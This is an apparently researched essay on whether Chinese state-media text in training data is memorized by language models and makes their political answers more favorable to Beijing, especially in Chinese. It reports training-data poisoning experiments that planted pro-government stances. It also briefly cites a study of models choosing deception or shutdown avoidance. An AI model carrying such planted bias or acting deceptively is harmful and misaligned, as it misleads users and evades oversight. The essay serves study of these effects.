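A model can fail this test on a text it has partly memorized, because training may make an ending much more probable without making it the most probable one. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 70B, which had trained on *The Da Vinci Code*. They counted a passage as memorized if Llama gave it a higher probability than any passage in a book the same author published after Llama's training data ended. By this standard, Llama had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but it could reliably reproduce only 12.3% of it word for word, even with 100,000 attempts at each passage.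 A failed completion is therefore weak evidence that a model never trained on a text.

### How many copies it takes

Widely copied texts may also be simpler or more famous, which could make them easier to memorize. To isolate the effect of copying, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models on the same English web corpus and added texts to the data for one model in each pair. These included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, and questions from standard AI tests. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they removed 7,540 overlapping documents from the original corpus.

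The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The added texts made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus. The test uses loss, the model's average penalty per token. The score is the probability that a random training text has a lower loss than a random text of the same kind that the researchers left out, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

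| Copies in training | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One copy was barely detectable, while 64 copies gave almost perfect results. It took more copies to produce verbatim recall than to produce a measurable drop in loss. When the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage lowered its loss significantly, but differences in verbatim recall appeared only at 16 copies.

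The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is the same rate as 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens that Meta trained Llama 3.1 on. However, the larger Hubble models needed fewer copies to memorize a text than the smaller ones did. Llama 3.1 405B is about 50 times their size, so it would probably need far fewer than 2,400.

Memorization also depended on when a text appeared in training. In tests with the 1-billion-parameter model, texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training were not measurably memorized at the end. Texts that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread across the whole run. If a developer saves highly rated web pages for the end of training, the model may memorize any official articles among them more strongly.

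These results suggest that official slogans should be easier to find in a model than whole articles. A model might not be able to recite any of a script that was reprinted 30 times. But a slogan can appear in thousands of otherwise different articles, and deduplication will keep most of those articles.

### Edited copies

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models trained on original and deduplicated versions of a web corpus. Deduplication reduced memorization of passages that originally had up to about 100 copies, but not of those with more, possibly because it missed some near-duplicates.

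Near-duplicates can reinforce one another almost as well as exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten copies of an artificial 100-token passage into a book and trained an existing model on it. A test based on loss scored 0.90, on the same scale as the table above. When the researchers replaced four tokens in every copy but the first, the score fell only to 0.87. With 32 replacements it was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy.

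Liu and colleagues made much larger changes, creating up to 2,000 versions of a text and replacing about half the tokens in each with random ones. After training on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original. Both experiments gave extra training to finished models, so the effect in ordinary pretraining could be weaker. Still, the results suggest that the small edits that help a script survive deduplication do little to prevent memorization.

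### Official Chinese phrases in commercial models

AI companies could have noticed official text in their data and excluded it, as Good Authority points out. Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether commercial models could complete official phrases.

*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the researchers' companion site, describes a test using 1,000 phrases from state-coordinated media and 1,000 from CulturaX, each a 20-gram. The researchers chose the phrases with LASSO, a statistical method that here selected those most useful for telling the two collections apart. Each model received the first half of a phrase and had to continue it at temperature 0. The researchers counted the phrase as memorized if the normalized edit distance between the model's continuation and the actual ending was below 0.4, so a 20-character ending could have seven wrong characters and still count.

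The original test covered GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3, which completed 3% to 10% of the official phrases. Waight and colleagues describe this as matching or exceeding the rate for general web text. With 1,000 phrases in each group and rates near 5%, chance could easily produce a gap of almost two percentage points, so a small gap for one model is weak evidence of a real difference.

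Even equal completion rates for official and ordinary phrases are some evidence that companies did not filter out official text, since a model trained without it should complete fewer official phrases than ordinary ones. This assumes that the two sets of phrases are equally easy to complete.

#### The 2026 repetition

The researchers later gave the same 2,000 phrases to ten newer models: Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, and Qwen3-Max. These models completed the phrases much more often than the older ones did, and they again completed official phrases at least as often as phrases from web text.

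Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The researchers originally compared only the start of each answer with the expected ending. When they repeated the test, they looked for the best match anywhere in the answer, because newer models often begin with comments or repeat the question. They rescored the older models' answers the same way, but those answers were limited to 64 tokens, compared with 256 for the newer models, and a longer answer has more chances to match. The newer models also received an instruction to continue the text directly without commenting on it.

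These changes affect official and web phrases alike, so they complicate comparisons between old and new models more than comparisons between the two kinds of phrase within one model. The researchers' code can still apply the original scoring rule, which would show how much of the increase depends on the new rule.

### Whether a completion shows that a text was in training

A model can sometimes complete a text it never trained on. To measure how often this happens, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries written after that data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage exactly.

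| Length of the ending | Completed, from training data | False-positive rate, from newer passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For the short endings, the false-positive rate was about a quarter of the completion rate for training passages. The official phrases also have short endings, each half of a 20-gram, and the scoring rule allows many errors, both of which make chance matches more likely. But the models were given much shorter openings than in the Wikipedia test, which makes guessing harder. The 1.84% therefore can't simply be subtracted from the results for commercial models.

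Official language should be easier to guess than most prose. Anyone familiar with Chinese politics can finish "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a" with "New Era". *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a way to identify such endings. It compares the probability of an ending after its own opening with its average probability after 5,000 random openings. If the ending isn't much more likely after its own opening, it is simply common.

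By this measure, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would label as memorized in the largest LLaMA and OPT models tested were consistent with common text. The proportion was highest for four-token endings, such as the names of politicians and countries, and generally rose with model size. Better guessing could therefore explain part of the increase in the 2026 results too.

For official text, however, a common ending can still be evidence of exposure, because it would be hard for a model to learn from recipes or football reports that "New Era" follows those words. But the completion can't show which documents the model learned it from, since the phrase also appears in encyclopedias, foreign news reports and essays by the party's critics.

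Liu and colleagues tested whether a model must train on a passage's exact text to complete it. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters, found about 152,000 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete, deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When the researchers also deleted every passage that shared at least five consecutive tokens with any of the originals, the figure fell to about 1%, and the remaining cases were mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

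The researchers took a sample of the passages that the new model could still complete, searched the original data, and found near-duplicates of every one. This makes it much harder to prove that a company used one particular article. It matters less for the argument about official text, because a near-duplicate of a scripted article is usually another version of the same script. Cooper and colleagues likewise treat near-duplicates as part of the training data.

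### What the comparison phrases would need to control for

The existing test compares phrases typical of state media with phrases typical of CulturaX. LASSO tends to favor phrases that appear often in one collection and rarely in the other, so the official phrases are probably more repetitive than ordinary official prose. Some of the web phrases could be advertisements or standard website notices, which models can also memorize easily. If so, the test compares two kinds of formulaic text, and its results are weak evidence of how well models remember ordinary text from either source.

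A stronger test would use comparison phrases that match the official ones in several respects:

- **Length and format:** the openings and endings should be equally long, and every model should get the same instructions and answer limit.
- **Frequency:** each official phrase should have a counterpart, perhaps from commercial news, that occurs about as often in a public corpus. This would show whether models remember official phrases better than other repeated phrases.
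- **Predictability:** the endings should be about equally easy to guess for a model trained without official text.
- **Exposure:** some phrases should come from official articles published after the model's training data ended, so that researchers can measure how often it guesses correctly.

The last of these is especially difficult for official text because new articles reuse old slogans. Cooper and colleagues had a similar problem with a recent *Hunger Games* novel, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so they removed the quotations before using the novel as a comparison. If researchers removed every old slogan from a new official article, only its less formulaic sentences would remain. They would then have to compare these with similarly plain sentences from older articles, such as reports of particular floods or meetings.

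Researchers could also check whether a model completes an official ending after unrelated openings, as Tiwari and colleagues do. Their method requires the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide, and it hasn't been adapted to post-trained models.

### Reciting a phrase and agreeing with it

A model that completes a slogan may still describe the policy behind it critically, so the completion rates provide no information about favorability.

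*Hubble* contains evidence that memorized text may not affect answers to differently worded questions. Wei and colleagues added questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to the training data. When tested on these questions in a different format, the models did worse than on questions that were not in the training data.

Models can learn facts better from varied wording than from exact copies. In an experiment with biographies, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases of each biography was better at supplying facts about a person from the name alone than one trained on a high number of exact copies. If official news works in a similar way, a thousand local reports that praise a policy in different words could influence a model's answers more than a thousand identical reprints, even though they would be harder to detect with a completion test.

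## What happens when official text is added to training

Waight and colleagues added official text to the training of Llama-2-13b, which Meta released in 2023, to find out whether such text changes how a model describes a government, and not only which phrases it can complete.

### The experiment on Llama 2

Waight and colleagues gave the model additional pretraining on either scripted articles, other articles from state-controlled media, or general web text from CulturaX. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. They tested the model at ten points, from 6,400 to 64,000 training documents.

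The companion page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* explains the comparison. The baseline was a Llama 2 model with instruction tuning but no additional pretraining. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the baseline or a model trained on the additional text gave the more favorable answer, with the two answers shown in no fixed order. The score is the proportion of prompts on which the model with additional pretraining gave the more favorable answer. If the additional text made no difference, the score should be about 0.5.

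The score on Chinese prompts about China's leaders, institutions and politics was about 0.8 after training on only 6,400 scripted documents. All three collections raised the score above 0.5, and scripted media raised it most.

The score measures how often the answers became more favorable, but not by how much. A score of 0.8 could mean that four out of five answers became slightly warmer in tone or that they reversed completely.

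At least one answer reversed. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model answered that "China is an autocratic country", as Good Authority reports in translation. The model with additional pretraining answered that "China is not an autocratic country" and described its socialist system as a form of democracy. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, that pretraining used 64,000 scripted documents, ten times as many as it took to reach 0.8. The researchers chose this example for publication, so it shows a possible effect of the training, not necessarily a typical one.

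### How much of the effect is due to official text

The 80% figure can't be credited entirely to official articles, because ordinary web text also made the answers more favorable. CulturaX contains some official text, and at the 1.64% match rate, 6,400 of its Chinese documents would include about 105 matches. Many of the other documents come from websites that follow censorship rules. Meta also trained Llama 2 mainly on English, so further training on almost any Chinese text could change how it answers Chinese questions.

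The gap between the scripted and CulturaX versions is therefore a better measure of the official text's effect. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) uses this comparison when it reports that scripted news caused more pro-government responses than other Chinese text. GPT-4o judged all three versions, so a general bias in its judgments is unlikely to explain the gap.

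It is harder to explain why scripted articles had more effect than other state-controlled news. Their wording may be more favorable. Scripts are also especially common in coverage of diplomacy and national politics, so the scripted collection probably contained more material on the test's subjects. To separate these explanations, researchers would need scripted and unscripted articles about the same events.

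A recent experiment on a different political question did match its training texts by subject. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found that models accepted arguments more readily from left-leaning users than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on text about the same 52,304 subjects from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. The training could largely erase the models' preference or reverse it, depending on the text.

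This result also helps answer the objection that Llama 2 is an old model. Qwen3 is two years newer, and Waight and colleagues repeated their own experiment on Llama 3.1. Newer models clearly still respond to political text in later training, though neither experiment involved a model as large as current commercial ones.

### Why the effect carries over to some languages more than others

The effect was stronger on Chinese prompts than on English ones. According to the companion page, it spread most to other languages with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. The researchers attribute this to shared tokens.

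The word for "democracy" is 民主 in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and Japanese. If training on mainland news changes what the model associates with these characters, that change can also affect its answers to Japanese questions containing them. The English word "democracy" uses different tokens, so the change can carry over to English only if the model has learned to connect the two words. Related scripts overlap only in part. For example, "economy" is 经济 in simplified Chinese, 經濟 in traditional Chinese and 経済 in Japanese.

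Spillover into traditional Chinese matters politically because it is the standard script in Taiwan. Text that the Chinese government wrote for mainland readers could affect the answers people in Taiwan get in their own script.

#### One document in another language

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much a model learns in one language from text in another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as a fictional company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and wrote many differently worded documents about each one. They then trained bilingual models from scratch, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures to a fact in each language. Their transfer score is:

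score from B to A = 100 × β_B ÷ β_A

Here β_A is the average gain in accuracy on questions in language A from one exposure in A, and β_B is the gain on the same questions from one exposure in language B. A score of 100 means a document in B raises accuracy on those questions as much as a document in A.

For English and Arabic, the score averaged over both directions was 0.9 in a model with 360 million parameters. At that rate, it takes about 110 documents in one language to teach the model as much in the other language as one document written in that language. For English and Russian, the score was 1.9. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9, which still means it takes about 17 documents in one language to match one in the other.

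To find the cause, the researchers trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens, with a separate set for each copy. The score was about zero, meaning the model learned the same language twice without connecting the two versions. When the researchers made the two versions of each token share 20% of the numbers that represent them inside the model, the score was 8.6. At 50%, it was 82.7.

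This would explain why what a model learns in Chinese transfers more easily to Japanese than to English. Tests of finished models are consistent with this. *ECLeKTic* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred knowledge much better between languages with the same script, and that it also transferred knowledge well between Chinese and Japanese. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) finds that shared vocabulary accounts for a significant part of the differences in transfer between languages.

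#### What shared tokens don't explain

The meaning of the shared tokens matters too. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) compares models whose two languages shared all, some or none of their vocabulary. Models with no shared tokens did worst in every language pair, but sharing tokens with similar meanings helped far more than sharing tokens with different meanings. Chinese and Japanese have both kinds. An example of the second is 手紙, which means "letter" in Japanese and "toilet paper" in traditional Chinese.

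There is also evidence against a simple link between overlap and transfer. In *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026), transfer between English and Spanish held up when the researchers wrote both in a phonetic alphabet, even though this reduced their shared vocabulary. In the China experiment, Waight and colleagues also found relatively strong spillover into Korean, even though it mostly uses its own alphabet.

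Political stances may also transfer between languages more easily than facts do. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained Phi3.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B to prefer either left-wing or right-wing answers, using only statements from English-language party manifestos. The models' opinions then shifted almost equally in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

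This is much more transfer than Gaber and colleagues found, but the experiments differ. The five languages share an alphabet, and the models already knew all of them before the political training. That training also taught the models to agree or disagree with statements, which may transfer to another language more easily than the name of a company. Official Chinese news contains both facts and attitudes, so a model trained on it might become a little more favorable to Beijing in English without repeating most of the claims it would make in Chinese.

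### From added text to ordinary pretraining

Good Authority advises caution about the Llama 2 experiment because recently added documents have more influence on a model. The official articles were added after all of Meta's pretraining. In a normal corpus, they would be scattered among trillions of other tokens, and later text could weaken what the model learned from them.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of when documents are added to training, using a different subject. Models with 6.9 billion parameters were trained from scratch with added artificial documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. The models then chose between two actions in situations involving, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. When documents about good behavior were spread throughout training, at about 1% of the tokens, the share of bad choices fell from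 45% to 9%. Adding about a tenth as many of these documents near the end of training changed the base model even more.

The experiment found that each document has more influence when it appears late in training, so the Llama 2 result probably exaggerates what the same articles would do in ordinary pretraining. But it also found that documents making up only 1% of a corpus can change a model's behavior even when they are spread throughout it.

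That 1% isn't equivalent to the 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX that match official wording, because Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each situation in their main test, while official news covers many subjects that people don't ask chatbots about. Documents about bad behavior had a much smaller effect, raising the share of bad choices from 45% to 51%, and made no difference on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. The effect of added text can therefore depend heavily on its content and on how closely it matches the question.

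The Llama 2 experiment also used an unusually high concentration of official text. Every document added in the scripted version was official, whereas a web corpus mixes official articles with many other documents, some of which may contradict them.

In an early experiment, partisan text usually moved models in the direction of the text, as happened with Llama 2, but most of the changes were small. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing material and tested them with a political questionnaire scored from −10 to 10. Text from left-leaning Reddit forums moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03, a large shift in the liberal direction, but news articles moved it by an average of only 0.64 points.

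### The missing experiment on copies

Waight and colleagues varied the source of the text and the number of documents, but not how many times the model trained on the same article, so the experiment can't show whether reprinting makes official text more influential.

The training documents may have included copies that no one measured. Each script had appeared in at least ten newspapers, so the collection of scripted articles probably contains many versions of the same scripts. If the researchers drew documents at random from a collection of 530,694 articles in which every script had ten versions, about 10% of the first 6,400 documents would have another version in the sample, rising to 69% at 64,000 documents. Adding more documents would also add more copies, so the researchers couldn't tell from the results which of the two caused an effect.

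A better experiment would start with a corpus from which researchers had removed known official articles. They would then train several otherwise identical models on different mixtures:

| Official text added | Different scripts | Versions of each | Documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A few scripts | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| The same scripts, copied | 400 | 16 identical copies | 6,400 |
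| The same scripts, rewritten | 400 | 16 different wordings | 6,400 |
| Many scripts | 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 |

Ordinary text would make up the rest of the training data, so every model would train on the same total amount of text. The researchers would spread the official documents randomly through training so that they didn't gain extra influence from coming last.

Comparing 400 single scripts with 16 copies of each would show what copying adds. If the copies had as much effect as 6,400 different scripts, repetition alone could explain the influence of mass reprinting. If they had little more effect than the 400 scripts, the range of official writing would matter more than the number of websites that reprint it. The rewritten versions would show whether models learn attitudes better from varied wording than from exact copies, as they do with facts.

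The drawback of using real scripts is that any model has already been trained on a lot of other text about China. Researchers could avoid this by inventing the subject, as Gaber and colleagues did. For example, they could write official articles that praise a reform in a fictional country and independent articles that criticize it. They could do this for many reforms, randomly assign each one 20, 100 or 1,000 copies of the favorable articles, and then ask the model about each reform in several languages.

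Training one model on all the reforms would cost much less than training separate models, since each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. However, praise for one reform might make the model more favorable to the whole fictional government, including its other reforms. Measuring that general effect would still require separate models.

### Whether the effect survives post-training

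Studies of whether post-training removes the attitudes of a base model disagree, partly because they use different kinds of post-training.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found an average correlation of 0.88 between the political stances of training documents and those of the resulting models on eight policy issues. In Olmo 3, the base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished assistant. The post-training data also leaned the same way as the pretraining data, and more strongly, so the assistant could have kept its stances from pretraining or learned them again in post-training.

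Tice and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all their models identical post-training. They found that a change in a base model can persist through post-training or reverse. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added documents about good behavior made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them. Added documents about bad behavior made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training it did better than the model that never received them.

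The post-training in that experiment didn't target the behavior being tested, and it left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. A company that trains its assistant specifically to discuss governments even-handedly might remove much more of what it learned in pretraining.

Other experiments suggest that post-training can change a model's stances. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the stances of small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. Instruction tuning changed them quickly and strongly, and different instruction datasets gave the same base model different values. Later preference training changed them little. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first taught models to favor the majority opinions of either Republicans or Democrats. A second round of instruction tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed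 the preference, however strong it was. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, left most of the preference in place when the mixture was balanced. But these preferences came from post-training, and may be easier to remove than ones a model absorbed from trillions of tokens of pretraining.

An assistant can also sound neutral while retaining what it learned. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the base model attacked the policy, while the assistant described it neutrally. Tam had previously found a pattern in the assistant's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. On 84 prompts, the assistant's scores on this pattern covered less than a quarter of the base model's range. The pattern remained, though, and artificially strengthening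 it could make the assistant write partisan text. The comparison of ranges is less certain, because Tam identified the pattern in the assistant and it may not measure partisanship in the base model.

If post-training mostly suppresses political attitudes, they could reappear in situations the training didn't cover, perhaps including questions in another language. Weeber and colleagues found that political training in English carried over to four other Western languages, but they didn't test Chinese. An American company could train its assistant to be balanced in English and still leave its Chinese answers closer to what the base model learned from the Chinese web.

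## How models answer about China in Chinese and in English

Researchers outside the AI companies can ask a commercial model the same question in two languages, although they can't retrain it without official text to see how its answers would change. Both answers come from one model, so the company, parameters and training data are the same. Official text had its largest effect on Llama 2's Chinese answers, so if commercial models learned from similar text, they should also describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

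### The original audit and its repetition

The original audit by Waight and colleagues covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3. In a blinded test using questions about China, nine annotators found the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favorable than the answer to the English version in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, UC San Diego reports a rate no different from chance. If the models gave more favorable answers about everything in Chinese, the annotators should have found a gap on those questions too.

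As in the Llama 2 experiment, the percentage shows how often one answer was more favorable, but not by how much.

Researchers' questions may differ from the ones people actually ask, so Waight and colleagues also used real prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and from Chinese question-and-answer sites, with language models judging the answers. They found the same pattern, and the gap grew with model size. It also appeared for questions about Russia and North Korea. Beijing has friendly relations with both governments, so that last finding fits the idea that models learned from official Chinese text.

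The researchers later repeated the audit with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Their page *Model Audit* describes the method:

1. Each model answers 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions in six nations, once in English and once in Chinese.
2. Google Translate converts each answer into the other language, so that a judge can compare the two in the same language.
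3. Six language models judge which answer is more positive, with the order randomized.
4. The score is the average share of judges who chose the answer to the Chinese question. A score of 0.5 means no gap.

Every model scored above 0.5 on questions about China. Four of the six judges were also among the models tested, but both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a judge's bias toward its own style would not obviously favor either language.

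The treatment of refusals matters more. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in one or both languages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. In the original audit, refusals went to the judges and usually lost to real answers. The new audit drops any question that the model refused in either language, so its scores cover only questions the model answered in both.

### Portuguese as a control

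A gap between Chinese and English answers could also come from switching from English to any other language. Companies probably test their models most carefully in English, and a model might be less critical of any government in a language it handles less well. To check this, researchers need a third language whose speakers have no particular stake in the dispute.

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Portuguese to test five Chinese models, five American models and one French model, from Mistral, on seven disputes between the United States and China. The models had to agree or disagree with a statement, and the researchers scored each answer from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US).

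Some models tend to agree with whatever they read, so the researchers also reversed each statement. For example, one version says that a formal American promise to defend Taiwan would help regional stability more than harm it, and the other says that the promise would do more harm than good. A model that agrees with both scores +1 and −1, which average to zero. Mistral's model agreed more readily than any other, yet its average was close to neutral.

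All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. The shift averaged 0.84 points, about a fifth of the scale, and ranged from 0.49 to 1.32 points across models. In Portuguese, the average shift toward China was only 0.12 points, and eight of the 11 models shifted that way. Switching from English to another language therefore explains little of the Mandarin result.

Portuguese is an imperfect control because it shares an alphabet and many word roots with English. A model's English answers might carry over to Portuguese more easily than to Chinese, whatever text it had trained on. Japanese or Korean would be a stricter test in this respect, though official Chinese text affected Llama 2's answers in both.

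#### An exception on Taiwan

There is also an exception that the averages don't show. The table gives the five American models' mean scores on four of the seven disputes, calculated from the researchers' results for each model.

| Dispute | English | Mandarin | Shift toward China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt and Road Initiative | 0.91 | −0.46 | 1.37 |
| South China Sea | 0.79 | −0.50 | 1.29 |
| Xinjiang | 0.70 | −0.32 | 1.02 |
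| Taiwan | 0.75 | 0.89 | −0.14 |

On Taiwan, the American models were slightly more pro-US in Mandarin than in English. Most of this difference came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, while the other three moved a little toward China. Official Chinese media write about Taiwan constantly, so if more official text simply led to more favorable answers, the models should have shifted strongly toward China. Models also learn from Taiwanese writing in Chinese, which may push their answers the other way. But the test used only one statement and its reversal for each dispute, so the exact wording could also explain the result.

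### Writing tasks and pictures

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested four models on 60 political issues using ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. People make such requests more often than they ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in Chinese and half in English. Another model then judged whether each text was wholly positive about the issue, wholly negative or somewhere in between.

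The table shows the percentage of texts that were wholly positive. The last column is the rise on China issues minus the rise on US issues.

| Model | China issues, English to Chinese | US issues, English to Chinese | Extra rise on China issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% to 22.1% | 10.2% to 18.5% | 7.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% to 16.7% | 10.7% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% to 30.2% | 6.1% to 11.1% | 14.3 points |
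| Qwen-3 | 6.3% to 29.5% | 4.1% to 9.2% | 18.1 points |

All four models were also more positive in Chinese about US issues, so about half of the rise that the two American models showed on China issues could come from a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese. The human test by Waight and colleagues, by contrast, found no gap on other subjects. Subtracting the rise on US issues is only a rough correction, because some of those issues also concern China. One is the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, and a positive text about that isn't favorable to Washington.

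The language gap also appears when models describe pictures. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open models that accept both images and text, seven of them Chinese. The images covered politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 protests and the detention camps in Xinjiang, and less sensitive ones for comparison. The researchers counted a response as state-aligned if it advanced the Chinese government's account. For example, one model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade.

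Over 21,708 trials, 15.98% of the responses to Chinese prompts were state-aligned, compared with 5.85% of those to English prompts. The rate was higher for Chinese prompts in every model. It rose from 7.1% in English to 18.7% in Chinese for the Chinese models, and from 1.6% to 6.4% for the two others, from Meta and Mistral. The increase was larger in percentage points for the Chinese models, but proportionally larger for the other two.

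The three human experts who checked a sample of 200 responses often disagreed about which were state-aligned. Compared with the experts' majority view, the main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was right about 86% of the responses it flagged as state-aligned but flagged only 44% of those it should have. If its accuracy was the same on the full set, the true rates would be about twice the measured rates. The difference between languages would hold only if the judge missed similar proportions in both.

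The models gave state-aligned responses 9.8% of the time when shown a picture of a subject, and 36.5% of the time when given the subject's name and asked for an introduction. This suggests that the framing comes mostly from what the models learned about these subjects from text, though that text could come from either pretraining or post-training.

### Models that don't fit the pattern

In the 2026 repetition by Waight and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.59 on China, a small gap between its Chinese and English answers. Its English answers were already strongly favorable, describing China's political system with the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy". Comparing a model's answers only with its own answers in another language can therefore make a very favorable model look almost neutral.

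To correct for this, the researchers' *Cross-Model Audit* also compares different models in the same language. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking, which gives each combination of model and language a strength *s*:

P(A is judged more favorable than B) = *s*_A ÷ (*s*_A + *s*_B)

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both languages, with about 40 times the strength of an average entry. The formula implies that judges would find its answer more favorable than the average entry's about 98% of the time.

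Some models do worse in English than in Chinese. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, such as whether it is a country and who governs it. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided phrases that signal Beijing's position. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 each passed one more question in Chinese than in English. Six of the ten American models did worse in Chinese, one did worse in English, and three scored the same in both.

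Ko suggests that Chinese developers may have deliberately tuned their models' English answers to persuade foreigners, but acknowledges that this is speculative. The result for DeepSeek Chat depends on four questions that it passed in Chinese and failed in English. Ko reports the difference as statistically significant, but an exact test doesn't support that, because all four questions would go the same way one time in eight if each were equally likely to go either way.

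The script may also have affected the answers. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked the questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may have led DeepSeek Chat to answer as if for a Taiwanese reader.

Chinese prompts also seem to affect political answers more than answers about general values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models questions from surveys of people's values. Both Chinese and American models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese changed this only slightly. If Chinese training text made models broadly more Chinese in outlook, asking in Chinese should have changed their answers more.

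#### Differences among Chinese models

Chinese models differ in how pro-China their answers are. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an October comparison by the testing company Vals AI, covers 25 models' answers to hundreds of politically sensitive questions in up to five languages. DeepSeek R1 was the most pro-China and Grok 4.7 the least. But the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro was less pro-China than three American models, and GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked in English whether China violates human rights.

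Most models, Chinese and American, were more favorable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, found a similar gap in Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Its answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

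### Rules that developers impose

A larger gap between Chinese and English answers in Chinese models could come from Chinese training text, but it could also come from the political rules that Chinese developers have to follow.

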